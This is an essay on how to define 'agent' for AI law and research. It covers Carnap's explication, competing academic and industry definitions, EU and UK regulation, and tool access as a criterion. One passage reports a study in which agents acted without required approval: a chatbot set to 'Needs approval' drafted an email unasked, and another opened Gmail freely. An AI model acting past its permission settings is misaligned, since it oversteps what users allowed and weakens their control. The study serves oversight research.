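# Conceptual Engineering of "Agent" for AI Governance and Safety

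## Background: conceptual engineering and the existing meanings of "agent"

Conceptual engineering is the practice of assessing and improving the concepts people use, as opposed to describing the ones they already have. "Agent" has become a candidate for this work because people who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now need the word. Companies sell "AI agents" that browse the web and write software, safety researchers study the risks of "agentic" systems, and legislators and ministries have begun using the term in official texts, including California's bill SB 1106 and China's 2026 policy on intelligent agents. The meaning of "agent" determines where a duty placed on agents applies, but people who use the word disagree about what it covers. One proposal is to stipulate a sharper meaning for a particular law or research field, whatever the word means elsewhere, and to tie that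 meaning to properties an inspector could observe. Candidates include the tools a system can operate, how much it does without a person's approval, and the length of task it can finish.

### Describing a concept and designing one

Philosophers have mostly treated "What is an X?" as a question with a right answer. In conceptual analysis, the traditional method, philosophers study how competent speakers apply a word and look for necessary and sufficient conditions, which every X meets and nothing else does. Conceptual engineers instead ask what a word should mean given some aim. They still consider how people use the word, but may depart from that usage.

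The best-known method of conceptual engineering is explication, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap named and set out most fully in a 1950 book on probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, describes explication as replacing an unclear, inexact concept (the explicandum) with a clearer and more exact one (the explicatum). Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides the work into two steps. The first is to clarify the old concept informally by separating the different meanings of an ambiguous word and listing cases where it plainly does or does not apply. Alfred Tarski, for instance, explicated "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", not as it occurs in "true friend". The second is to state explicit rules for the new concept, ideally a definition, in the vocabulary of the theory that will use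 it.

Carnap gave four criteria for judging an explication, all of them matters of degree. Similarity requires that people can use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter, but an explication may still overturn even clear cases. For example, zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish, as everyday speakers did, because the narrower class was more useful in biology. Exactness requires clear rules of use. Fruitfulness, for Carnap, meant that one can state many laws or generalisations with the new concept. Simplicity is the least important criterion and mostly breaks ties.

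Temperature is one of Carnap's own examples of a completed explication. "Warm" sorts things into rough classes, and someone coming in from the snow will classify a room differently from someone coming out of a sauna. "Warmer than" puts things in order. Temperature assigns them numbers, which allows distinctions of a few hundredths of a degree, too small to feel. The new concept is far more exact but stays close to the old one, since what people call warm usually has a higher temperature than what they call cold. It is also fruitful in Carnap's sense, because physicists can use it to write laws relating temperature to pressure and volume, which they could not do with "warm". People still say "warm", however, and Brun remarks of the parallel case of fish that the everyday concept suits fishmongers perfectly well.

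A definition of "agent" may come to resemble the definition of "planet", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats as a simple and largely unproblematic explication. Astronomers had found several objects resembling the nine known planets and had no binding rule for classifying them. In 2006 the members of the International Astronomical Union adopted a rule that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eight planets kept their status, but Pluto lost it because of the new definition rather than any new discovery about Pluto.

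An explicatum is more or less suitable for a purpose, rather than correct or incorrect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's account allows several explications of one concept to coexist, each for its own use. (Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject, but this mostly concerns whether to keep the old word.) Brun uses "explication" for re-engineering with theoretical purposes, and treats re-engineering for practical ends as a related method with the same structure but different standards of success. A statutory definition is of the practical kind. It won't be used to derive laws of nature, so it needs a standard other than fruitfulness, and the obvious substitute is how well a rule that uses the word covers the systems it is meant to cover.

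Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a concept's purpose central to defining it. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, distinguishes three ways to approach a question such as "What is knowledge?" A conceptual inquiry spells out the concept people already have. A descriptive inquiry examines the things they apply the word to and identifies the natural or social kind those things belong to. An analytical inquiry works out what purpose the concept serves and which concept would serve that purpose best. (The label is confusing, since conceptual *analysis* is closer to her conceptual inquiry.) Haslanger wanted accounts of gender and race that would help fight injustice, so she defined gender by social position, particularly relations of dominance and subordination, rather than by anatomy or psychology. On her approach, "the world by itself can't tell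 us what gender is", so people have to decide and are responsible for the decision. She also asks whether the purposes are legitimate, a question that Carnap's criteria do not raise but that certainly arises for a definition with legal force.

### The meanings already in use

In philosophy, "agent" usually means a being that can act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the modern version of this idea to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). Suppose you turn on a light, which alerts a burglar. On their view this is a single event, intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". You did both, because the event is intentional under at least one description. Davidson's work also gave rise to a causal theory, on which an action is intentional when the right mental states,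 such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause the movement in the right way.

Philosophers disagree about which beings qualify as agents. Davidson thought only humans do, because he held that attitudes such as belief and desire require language. Daniel Dennett proposed that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to something whenever doing so yields successful predictions. Others defend a "minimal agency" that requires no mental representations.

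Computer scientists needed a less demanding definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines an agent, in its chapter *Intelligent Agents*, as anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person has eyes and hands, and a robot has cameras and motors. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by displaying text, writing files and sending packets. Russell and Norvig concede that even a pocket calculator could be viewed as an agent that displays "4" when given "2 + 2 =", but say that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They expressly offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not for dividing the world into agents and non-agents. A legal definition has to make that division, so copying their sentence into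 a statute would use it for a purpose they ruled out.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the research of the time, tried to bring order to a term that was already slipping. They repeated a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses researchers on agents much as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses those who work on AI, and they warned that "agent" might become a "noise" term. Their weak notion of an agent has four properties:

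- autonomy: the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, beyond merely responding.

A stronger notion of "agent", common among AI researchers, also requires that people describe or build the system in mental terms such as belief and intention. Wooldridge and Jennings recognized that description alone is not enough, because one can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants current. Most adults find this absurd because they already understand the switch, and the mental terms don't help them understand it better.

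Lawyers and economists use "agent" for the role of acting for someone else, the principal. *AI Agents* (2025), a survey of agent systems, adds that the agent's decisions affect outcomes relevant to the principal's interests. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the examples of a company director, who owes duties to shareholders, and an attorney, who owes them to clients. The law of agency covers the scope of an agent's authority, loyalty, disclosure, and delegation to subagents. Whether somebody is an agent in this sense depends on their relationship to a principal, not on their inner workings.

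The sense now most common in the software industry is much newer. The programmer Simon Willison spent years collecting definitions of "agent". He once gathered 211 of them on Twitter, and a language model sorted them into 13 groups. By September 2025, he thought that people who build AI agents had more or less settled on one definition. *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) states it as "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM, or large language model, is a program that produces text in response to text.

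A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a web page or send an email by itself. Developers therefore wrap it in software called a scaffold, which supplies instructions, memory and tools. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search with particular keywords. If the model requests a search, the scaffold runs it, adds the results to the record of the conversation, and sends the whole record back to the model. This loop repeats until it reaches a stopping condition, such as a finished answer. The growing record serves as short-term memory, and developers can add longer-term memory as another tool. Willison (2025) also liked software engineer Solomon Hykes's ruder definition of an agent as an LLM "wrecking its environment in a loop". Hykes's diagram shows actions going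 out to an environment and feedback coming back, which is close to Russell and Norvig's picture with a language model in the middle.

The consensus that Willison described covers one community. In March 2025 OpenAI released a developers' kit for agents that fits the loop definition fairly well, and in July it released "ChatGPT agent", which operates a web browser. Willison recorded that at its developers' conference that October, the company defined an agent as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user", which is closer to the lawyers' sense. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found people in AI applying the word to everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps.

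Academic definitions vary nearly as much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven, from Russell and Norvig's to one for programs that simulate believable human behaviour. They find autonomy in all seven, though for Russell and Norvig's definition this requires reading autonomy into the word "acting". In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI*, the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton (2025) attribute the variety to the different purposes for which people introduced the concept.

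### One chatbot, several verdicts

A user asks a chatbot that can search the web which trains run on Sunday. The model outputs a query, the scaffold runs it and returns the results, and the model writes a reply.

By Russell and Norvig's definition, a chatbot with web search is an agent because it takes in keystrokes and search results and produces queries and text. It would also be an agent without web search, since displaying text on a screen counts as acting, so the definition does not capture the difference that web access makes. Chai and Railton report a narrower usage, in which systems that only recognise images or predict protein structures are not usually called agents because they take no action beyond prediction and categorisation.

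Wooldridge and Jennings's list gives a mixed result. The chatbot converses with people, responds to what they type, and issues its query without anyone's approval. Its initiative is doubtful because it does nothing until someone asks. A second search after a failed first one might count as initiative, but only on a lenient reading.

If agency requires intentional action, whether AI systems are agents depends on an old dispute about what it takes to have mental states. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI systems are not known to have mental states of the kind philosophers have traditionally discussed, and conclude that they seem to lack the basic characteristics of genuine agency. Someone who follows Dennett could answer that if "it is trying to find the Sunday timetable" reliably predicts a system's next query, there is no further question about whether it really has that goal. Davidson's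 language requirement once clearly separated human beings from everything else, but it is hard to apply to a program that writes fluent English, because one would first have to decide whether fluent output amounts to the linguistic competence he had in mind.

A lawyer would ask whom the chatbot acts for and with what authority. It selects sources on the user's behalf, and a bad selection could make her miss a train. But she has given it no power to commit her to anything, and the company that operates it has also instructed it, so it is unclear who the principal would be. The case would look different if she had authorised the system to buy the ticket.

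In the industry sense, whether a system is an agent depends on how its program runs, which the user cannot see. Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of the program's course the model determines. At their "tool call" level, people decide which functions run, and the model's output determines how they run, for example which search terms are used. In a "multi-step agent", the model's output also determines whether the program continues. A chatbot that searches once and then answers is at the lower level. One that keeps searching until the results suffice runs tools in a loop, so Willison would call it an agent, even though the two chatbots might look identical on the user's screen.

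An investigator with full access to the chatbot, including its source code, the model itself and a log of every search, could find out whether the program loops. That would settle whether the chatbot is an agent in the industry sense. She could also partly answer the lawyer's question by reading the terms of service. But she could not learn from any of this which sense a rule about agents should use, because that depends on a decision about what the word is for.

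This gap persists in recent work. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (November 2026), a paper for software engineers, warns that "agency" in philosophy and ethics means something rather different from what "agentic AI" means in software engineering.

### A precedent: defining "AI assistant"

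*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study by researchers mostly at Google, uses conceptual engineering to define a neighbouring term, "AI assistant". Section 2.2, in the chapter on definitions, distinguishes what an AI assistant *is* from what it *should be*, given the practical aims of the people asking, and explicitly takes up the second question. It illustrates the difference with the concept of chance. An analyst studies the everyday idea of chance, while an engineer builds the mathematical concept of a probability measure, a function that assigns numbers between zero and one to events according to fixed rules, because statisticians need it.

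They give two reasons for creating a definition of "AI assistant" instead of analysing the existing concept. First, the term was new, had little theory behind it, and was applied loosely to many technologies, so there might be no single stable concept to analyse. Second, a purpose-built definition would limit the ethical discussion to a well-defined class of systems and avoid distracting arguments about whether each example was a real assistant.

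These reasons apply only partly to "agent". The word is old, and some of its senses, especially the legal one, are quite stable. There is still no single concept to analyse, but this is because "agent" has several concepts behind it, whereas "AI assistant" may have had none. The other reason applies less well, because scholars can agree to set borderline examples aside, but a regulator can't when the company that owns a borderline system has a strong incentive to argue over whether it counts as an agent.

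Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface whose function (what its designers intend it to do) is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. They preferred this to a definition by capability because it still covers assistants that malfunction. If an assistant were by definition a system that does what its user expects, a system that sent an email its user never wanted would stop being an assistant at that moment. Defining assistants by function is therefore more useful for safety, but it makes whether a system counts as an assistant depend on developers' intentions, which are harder to inspect than a list of tools. Gabriel and colleagues also kept moral conditions out of the definition, so that people with opposed views about good assistants could share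 it.

Their definition includes the term "agent", which they use for a system that can perceive and act on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way. They do not mean the kind of agency humans have, and they do not claim that assistants have beliefs or desires. The result combines Russell and Norvig's formula with the goals and autonomy of Wooldridge and Jennings, and the phrase "on a user's behalf" adds the principal. It sets no threshold for how autonomous or goal-directed a system must be. A rule with penalties would need such a threshold, though an ethical survey does not.

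## Deciding what the definition is for and whether one is needed

Anyone defining "agent" for a rule or a research programme first needs to know the definition's purpose. The purpose determines who will apply the definition, what evidence they will have, and which mistakes they can tolerate. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers systems that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses systems that its purpose does give reason to cover. Drafters can rarely avoid both errors, so they have to decide which is worse.

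### Five jobs for a definition

The most familiar use of a definition is to set the scope of a law. Company lawyers apply the definition before a product launches, working from design documents. Regulators and judges may apply it years later, to whatever records they can make the company produce. Under-inclusion is usually worse than over-inclusion, because a regulator can leave a harmless system alone but has no power over a harmful one that the statute omits. Over-inclusion does less damage if the duties are light or if later provisions narrow them. California prefers broad umbrella definitions, which other laws reuse and narrow.

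An inventory lists the systems that an organisation runs. Its definition of "agent" should be wide, because an unnecessary entry wastes a few minutes, whereas nobody will check or switch off a system they don't know they have. The definition should also be easy to apply, because the person filling in the inventory may be an office manager who can see purchase records and account permissions but no source code. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) call an inventory the foundational compliance task for companies that provide agents in the EU. They say it should list an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, and they consider this more important than classifying the agent's architecture.

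A definition can also serve as a trigger that brings a duty into force, such as testing a system before release or reporting an incident. The developer's own engineers usually apply it, with full access to settings and logs. Thorough safety evaluations take up specialists' time, so a testing trigger that covered every timetable chatbot would leave less time for evaluating systems that can move money. A single incident report takes little effort, so a reporting trigger can be wider, although regulators who receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one.

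Researchers want a definition that makes their results comparable. They know their own systems well but know other teams' systems only from published descriptions. For comparing results, agreeing on a definition matters more than which one they choose. Suppose five systems make a single tool call and complete 90 percent of their tasks, while five others work through long loops and complete 50 percent. A team that counts all ten as agents will report a 70 percent success rate for agents, while a team that counts only the looping systems will report 50 percent. The rates differ because the teams defined "agent" differently, even though both measured the systems correctly.

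Finally, a developer may use the word "agent" in a safety claim, such as "our agents cannot spend money without a person's approval". Customers and outside evaluators have to check this by testing the systems and reading their permission settings. Under-inclusion is a much more serious error than over-inclusion here, because the developer could make the claim true by not counting the products that violate it as agents. Listing the products and their permissions instead would avoid this problem and make the word unnecessary.

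An organisation may reasonably use a wide definition for its inventory and a narrower one for its testing programme, because which error is more serious depends on what the definition is used for.

### What precision buys and what it costs

Legal scholars distinguish between rules, which are worded precisely, and standards, which are open-ended. In an example from Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), a police officer enforcing a rule against driving faster than 55 miles per hour only has to find out how fast the car was going. Under a standard such as "ensure safe driving", she would also have to decide what counts as safe. Schauer regards the difference as one of degree. Defining agents as "software that runs tools in a loop" is close to a rule, and defining them as "systems with significant autonomy" is close to a standard.

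Schauer describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation. Legislators who want only responsible people to drive may set a minimum age of sixteen, knowing that some younger people would drive responsibly and some older people don't. The generalisation is entrenched if officials follow it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. An officer who let a careful fifteen-year-old drive on would be treating the age limit as a rule of thumb. Some over- and under-inclusion therefore comes with any rule and does not prove bad drafting. A precise definition of "agent" will have the same problem. If the purpose is to catch systems that can do damage before anyone notices, the loop definition covers a chatbot that searches repeatedly for train times but misses a program that makes one large bank transfer on a model's output without anyone's approval.

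Officials also find it easier to make exceptions to a rule that is too broad than to extend one that is too narrow. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest exception, while excluding bears and pigs seems a bolder use of authority, even if the reason for excluding dogs applies to them too. He warns that this impression depends on assumptions about which misuse of official power is worse. Still, this difference favours a broad definition where a regulator, and not the legislature, will have to correct it.

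In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analyses the choice in economic terms. He distinguishes rules from standards by timing, since legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply because everyone who wants to comply has to work out what the standard requires. People are also more likely to comply with a law if they can learn its content cheaply in advance.

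Some invented figures show how this works for "agent". Suppose a precise definition takes £2 million of research and consultation to write, and each company then spends £1,000 finding out whether it applies to them. A vague definition takes £200,000 to write, but each company then spends £10,000 on legal advice. The precise definition costs £1.8 million more to write and saves £9,000 per company, so it is cheaper overall if more than 200 companies have to apply it. Now suppose the technology changes so fast that officials have to write the precise definition, but not the vague one, three times, and companies have to check it each time. The extra writing cost rises to £5.8 million, the saving falls to £7,000 per company, and the break-even point rises to about 830 companies. Wide use of agents therefore favours a precise definition, but rapid changes in their design weaken the case for one.

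Kaplow's later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, meaning how finely it distinguishes kinds of behaviour. "Any software that can send a payment" is a crude category, but a company can apply it before launch. A court could also draw very fine distinctions after the event. People who ask for a sharper definition of "agent" may want more detail, more advance notice, or both, and a short definition is enough to give notice.

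### The case for stipulating

A company that can check a definition against its own product before launch knows which duties it will have, and can budget for them or redesign the product. Small firms gain most, since they can't keep lawyers on hand to predict how a court will interpret "significant autonomy". The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, consulted firms about agentic AI and reported that smaller organisations, start-ups and sole traders in particular needed clarity and guidance. This concerned data protection and privacy requirements, so it supports clearer rules in general more than a definition of "agent". MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), a news summary, reports that firms wanted rules that concern outcomes and vary with a system's level of autonomy.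 That request is more relevant, because somebody would have to define those levels.

Precision also makes a case easier to prove. An inspector can show from a log that a system sent forty emails without anyone's approval. She would need expert witnesses to show that it had "significant autonomy", and the company would hire its own. Two inspectors who read the same log will usually reach the same conclusion, so companies in different places can expect the same treatment.

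Bent (2025) makes the argument from research in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. Bent describes two papers about agents from the same AI conference. In one, the agents are language models connected in a hierarchical framework to make medical decisions. In the other, they are programs that learn tasks such as hide-and-seek by trial and error. Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems, have the same problem. According to Bent, competing benchmarks for "agents" measure whichever features their creators assumed to be important, without fully defining the word, and this makes research harder to reproduce.

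Bent argues from examples and does not measure how far scores on the different suites diverge. A shared definition might also help less than Bent expects. Two teams could agree on what an agent is and still test systems with different tools, time limits and instructions. If they published those details, readers could compare their results even without a shared definition.

Bent also expects the confusion to spread into policy, because officials rely on what companies and journalists tell them. Anthropic defined agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, required only that a model decide the order of an application's steps. The technology news outlet VentureBeat included software that can "reason and perform specific business tasks".

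As a remedy, Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through plans with several steps, and keep some representation of its environment from one interaction to the next. Simple chatbots fail these tests. Bent treats language models with access to tools as an edge case that depends on how developers have connected the tools, but these are the systems legislators most want to classify. Some researchers would rather keep a broad definition, because a strict one might exclude valuable research. That is a good reason for journals and funders to accept loose uses of the word, but it has little bearing on how a statute should define it.

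Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that loose definitions have produced rules that are too broad and too narrow at once. They compared eleven laws, guidelines and policy frameworks with technical documentation from six developers. The G7 group of countries, for instance, aims its principles at the "most advanced" models. Osmond and Jego object that a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older and smaller one is highly agentic if somebody runs it in a loop with permission to change a database. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' own data protection authority, reserves "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents, which leaves out a single agent with the same tools. Osmond and Jego want regulators to look instead at what makes a system act autonomously:

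- the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model;
- the permissions on its tools;
- the sandbox, which isolates it from other systems;
- the orchestration code, which runs the loop.

An inspector could examine everything on this list, which makes it a good starting point for a definition. Osmond and Jego are less convincing when they claim that loose definitions have already opened gaps in the law, because some of the texts they criticise, including the Supervisor's, describe a technology and impose no duties. Their proposed definition is also risky. It covers systems that pursue goals with "minimal human intervention" while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails", so on a literal reading, a system that broke through its guardrails would no longer count as agentic. Gabriel and colleagues avoided this problem when they defined AI assistants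 by their intended function.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 peer-reviewed articles and calls definitions the foundation of effective governance. It takes this point from Bent, so it is not independent evidence. It also discusses the framework for agentic AI that Singapore published in January 2026. The framework describes some common features of agents but acknowledges that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent". Singapore could still issue useful guidance because following it is voluntary and nobody needed to know exactly which systems it covered.

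### The case against a separate category

The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", and Nannini and colleagues regard the omission as deliberate. Legislators wanted to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture, so that they would not have to revise the definitions whenever designs changed. Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that books travel fits every part of this definition, because it works with more or less supervision, changes its plan as results come in, and alters an airline's records. The Act separately defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. When a company builds an agent on somebody else's model, the model's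 provider and the agent's provider have different duties.

The European Commission says in its official guidance page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, that these two definitions are sufficient to cover agents. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities therefore apply to agents. Transparency rules have also applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. Agents that count as high-risk will face stricter requirements from December 2027 or August 2028.

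The properties that people associate with agents can still affect a provider's duties. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to manage that risk. A model can enter this class because its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) or because the European Commission designates it. The Commission states that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive in a designation. Officials therefore weigh these properties case by case, which is closer to a standard than to a rule.

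The Act therefore covers agents, but it could still handle them badly. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and admits that it can describe only what an agent "typically" contains, because the term has no legal definition. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Osmond and Jego criticise how the Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. A deployer can create much of the risk by taking a freely available model, putting it in a loop and connecting it to a live database. Defining "agent" would not solve either problem, because both concern what the duties are and who bears them. A definition would become useful once somebody had written special duties for agents and needed to specify which systems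 they cover.

UK regulators have also relied on existing law. On 30 October, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications set out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents in a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers with the regulators' expectations of firms that bring such agents to market.

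Eight days later Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) stated that the same consumer protection rules apply to such agents as to any other product, and Meta made its terms and conditions fairer after discussions with the regulator. Consumer law applies to businesses that deal with consumers, whatever they sell, so nobody had to settle whether Muse is an agent. Autonomy mattered only in deciding what the law required of Meta. The CMA expects suppliers to explain what may happen if customers give an agent more access or autonomy, and to make both easy to control.

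The same regulators had already acknowledged difficulties with this approach. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, published in March 2026, describes AI as changing from something people use into something that acts for them. Digital Watch's summary of that paper, *The future of agentic AI*, points out that one agent can trigger obligations under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once, and expose gaps between them. In April, as MLex reported, the DRCF warned that autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and user control. These are reasons for regulators to coordinate and perhaps for new duties, but they support a statutory definition only if some of those duties should apply to agents alone.

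### Triggers that avoid the concept

Legislators can often attach duties to something other than agency. A use trigger, for example, applies when somebody uses a system in a sensitive field. Under the AI Act, a system that screens job applicants is high-risk whether it is an elaborate agent or a simple scoring program. A use trigger works better than an agent trigger where the harm lies in the decision itself, since being rejected by a simple program is no better for an applicant than being rejected by an agent. Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means*, a law firm's briefing, describes a similar test in guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. Among other conditions, the system must make a decision about someone that has legal or similarly significant effects.

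Rules triggered by a system's use work poorly for systems that have no fixed use, or whose use sounds harmless. Nannini and colleagues list the duties that nine kinds of agent would face in the EU. For agents that write and deploy code, the main ones listed are transparency under the AI Act and, if the code ends up in digital products, product security under another law. Yet such agents may operate a company's cloud infrastructure, and a draft technical standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk.

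A trigger based on harm applies after someone has, for example, been injured or lost money. It is the best basis for compensation, because victims don't have to prove anything about a program's design, and it also suits a duty to report serious incidents. But it can't be used to require testing in advance, and it doesn't cover near misses.

Triggers based on the underlying model can apply before any product exists. A developer can estimate a training run's computation before starting it, so a threshold such as 10²⁵ operations gives clear notice. Testing the model once can also spare the makers of many products from repeating the tests. These triggers are the better approach to dangers that come from what a model knows or can work out, such as help with designing weapons, but they are poorly suited to dangers that come from deployment. For example, Osmond and Jego's older model with permission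 to change a database would fall below any threshold meant for the most advanced models.

Legislators can also single out large developers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced models, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Regulators can check revenue in a company's accounts, and small firms avoid the cost of compliance. A revenue threshold therefore suits duties that need a large staff, such as writing and publishing a safety framework. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a company of five people can rent a powerful model and give it access to a customer's bank account.

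None of these triggers covers a system that has no fixed use, runs on a modest model, comes from a small company and has harmed nobody yet, but can send payments or delete files on its own. To cover it, legislators could use the actions themselves as a trigger. Nannini and colleagues say that an agent's legal position depends on three things, namely the type of external action, the field of use and the people affected. A duty could, for example, apply to any software in which a model's output can start a payment without a person's approval. This duty doesn't mention "agent", but an inspector would still check tools and approvals, as she would under a sharper definition of the word.

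## Tool access as a criterion

A language model can act only through its scaffold, so someone has to connect each function, account, network or device before the system can use it. These connections, and the system's permissions to use them, make up its tool access. They usually leave records, which makes tool access one of the easier properties to base a definition of "agent" on.

### What an inspector can check

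An inspector would probably begin with the list of tools the model may call, which developers often keep in a configuration file. *Mimosa Framework* (2026), a paper about a system of AI agents for scientific research, prints such a file. Each entry gives a tool's location and whether it is enabled. The developers enabled the tools for editing files, analysing images and running code, but disabled web search and browser control to limit what the agents could do and make results easier to reproduce.

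Many functions need credentials, such as a password or a digital key, to enter another system, and what those credentials permit matters more than the function's name. A "customer database" function with a read-only account can only look up records, but one with write access can also alter or delete them. The inspector can find these rights in the database's settings, but she also needs to know whose account the function uses. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security managers, includes this among its four questions for assessing an agent. A system that runs under an employee's account may be able to do everything the employee is allowed to do. For this reason, practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted every agent to come with evidence of "least privilege", meaning that it can reach only the data and tools it needs.

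Firewall and sandbox settings show which parts of a network the system can reach. California's SB 1106 includes a test of network access. A shell, a program that runs typed commands, needs separate attention because it can start almost any other program on the machine. An inspector would check spending authority by looking at the payment account's limits and the contract with the bank or payment provider.

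A system's settings record what it may do, but its access logs can show that it did something else. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking them, and the logged tool call was marked as not requiring approval. An inspector who read only the settings would have recorded a safeguard that didn't always work.

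A limit that exists only in the model's instructions is also weak. A prompt telling the model never to refund more than £50 works only as long as the model complies, whereas a payment service that rejects larger refunds enforces the limit whatever the model does. Nannini and colleagues likewise want an agent's privileges to be restricted outside the model.

### What developers disclose

Regulators may have the power to demand these records, but customers and researchers mostly depend on what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 prominent products up to the end of 2025. Its test of agency relies partly on tool access. Among other conditions, a product had to have write access to a computer, choose its own tools, and reliably make at least three tool calls without help.

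Developers often disclose which types of tools their products can use. The Index's entry for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lists the file system, shell commands and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. Developers disclose limits less consistently. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for only nine of the 30 products, and no documented guardrails for nine. Three programming agents required confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents required it only for high-risk steps such as payments. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so some companies may have safeguards that they haven't described publicly.

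Michael and Roesner tested five products from two companies and found that permissions could change with the mode of a single product. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval before every action that had a permission setting. In agent mode, ChatGPT used a remote browser that they could not set permissions for, and it opened Gmail there freely. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, once a session had access to a folder, it kept that access. The only ways they found to withdraw it permanently were using the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app. A public list of tools would not have revealed any of these behaviors. The sample is small, however, and the companies may have changed these settings since.

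*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) calls the lack of such information "capability opacity" and proposes a standard record of an agent's tools, credentials, memory, approval gates, logs and external actions. Companies could complete this record without publishing prompts or confidential documents, which removes one of their better reasons for refusing to disclose the information.

### Three ways to draw the line

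The simplest criterion counts a system as an agent if it has any tool at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes close to this, defining an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. This suited the research, because Anthropic could study individual tool calls without seeing the rest of its customers' systems. It would suit a testing duty less well. From a sample of almost a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible, so a duty triggered by any tool would cover a great deal of activity that somebody could undo. (The estimate is rough, since a Claude model made the classifications, and 0.8 percent of a million is still about 8,000 actions.)

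A legislator could instead list the tools that make a system an agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a possible starting point, *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. It groups tools into those for perception, such as internet search; reasoning, such as calculators; and action, such as log-ins, payment wallets, code execution, phone calls and robotic arms. A company can quickly check its product against a list like this.

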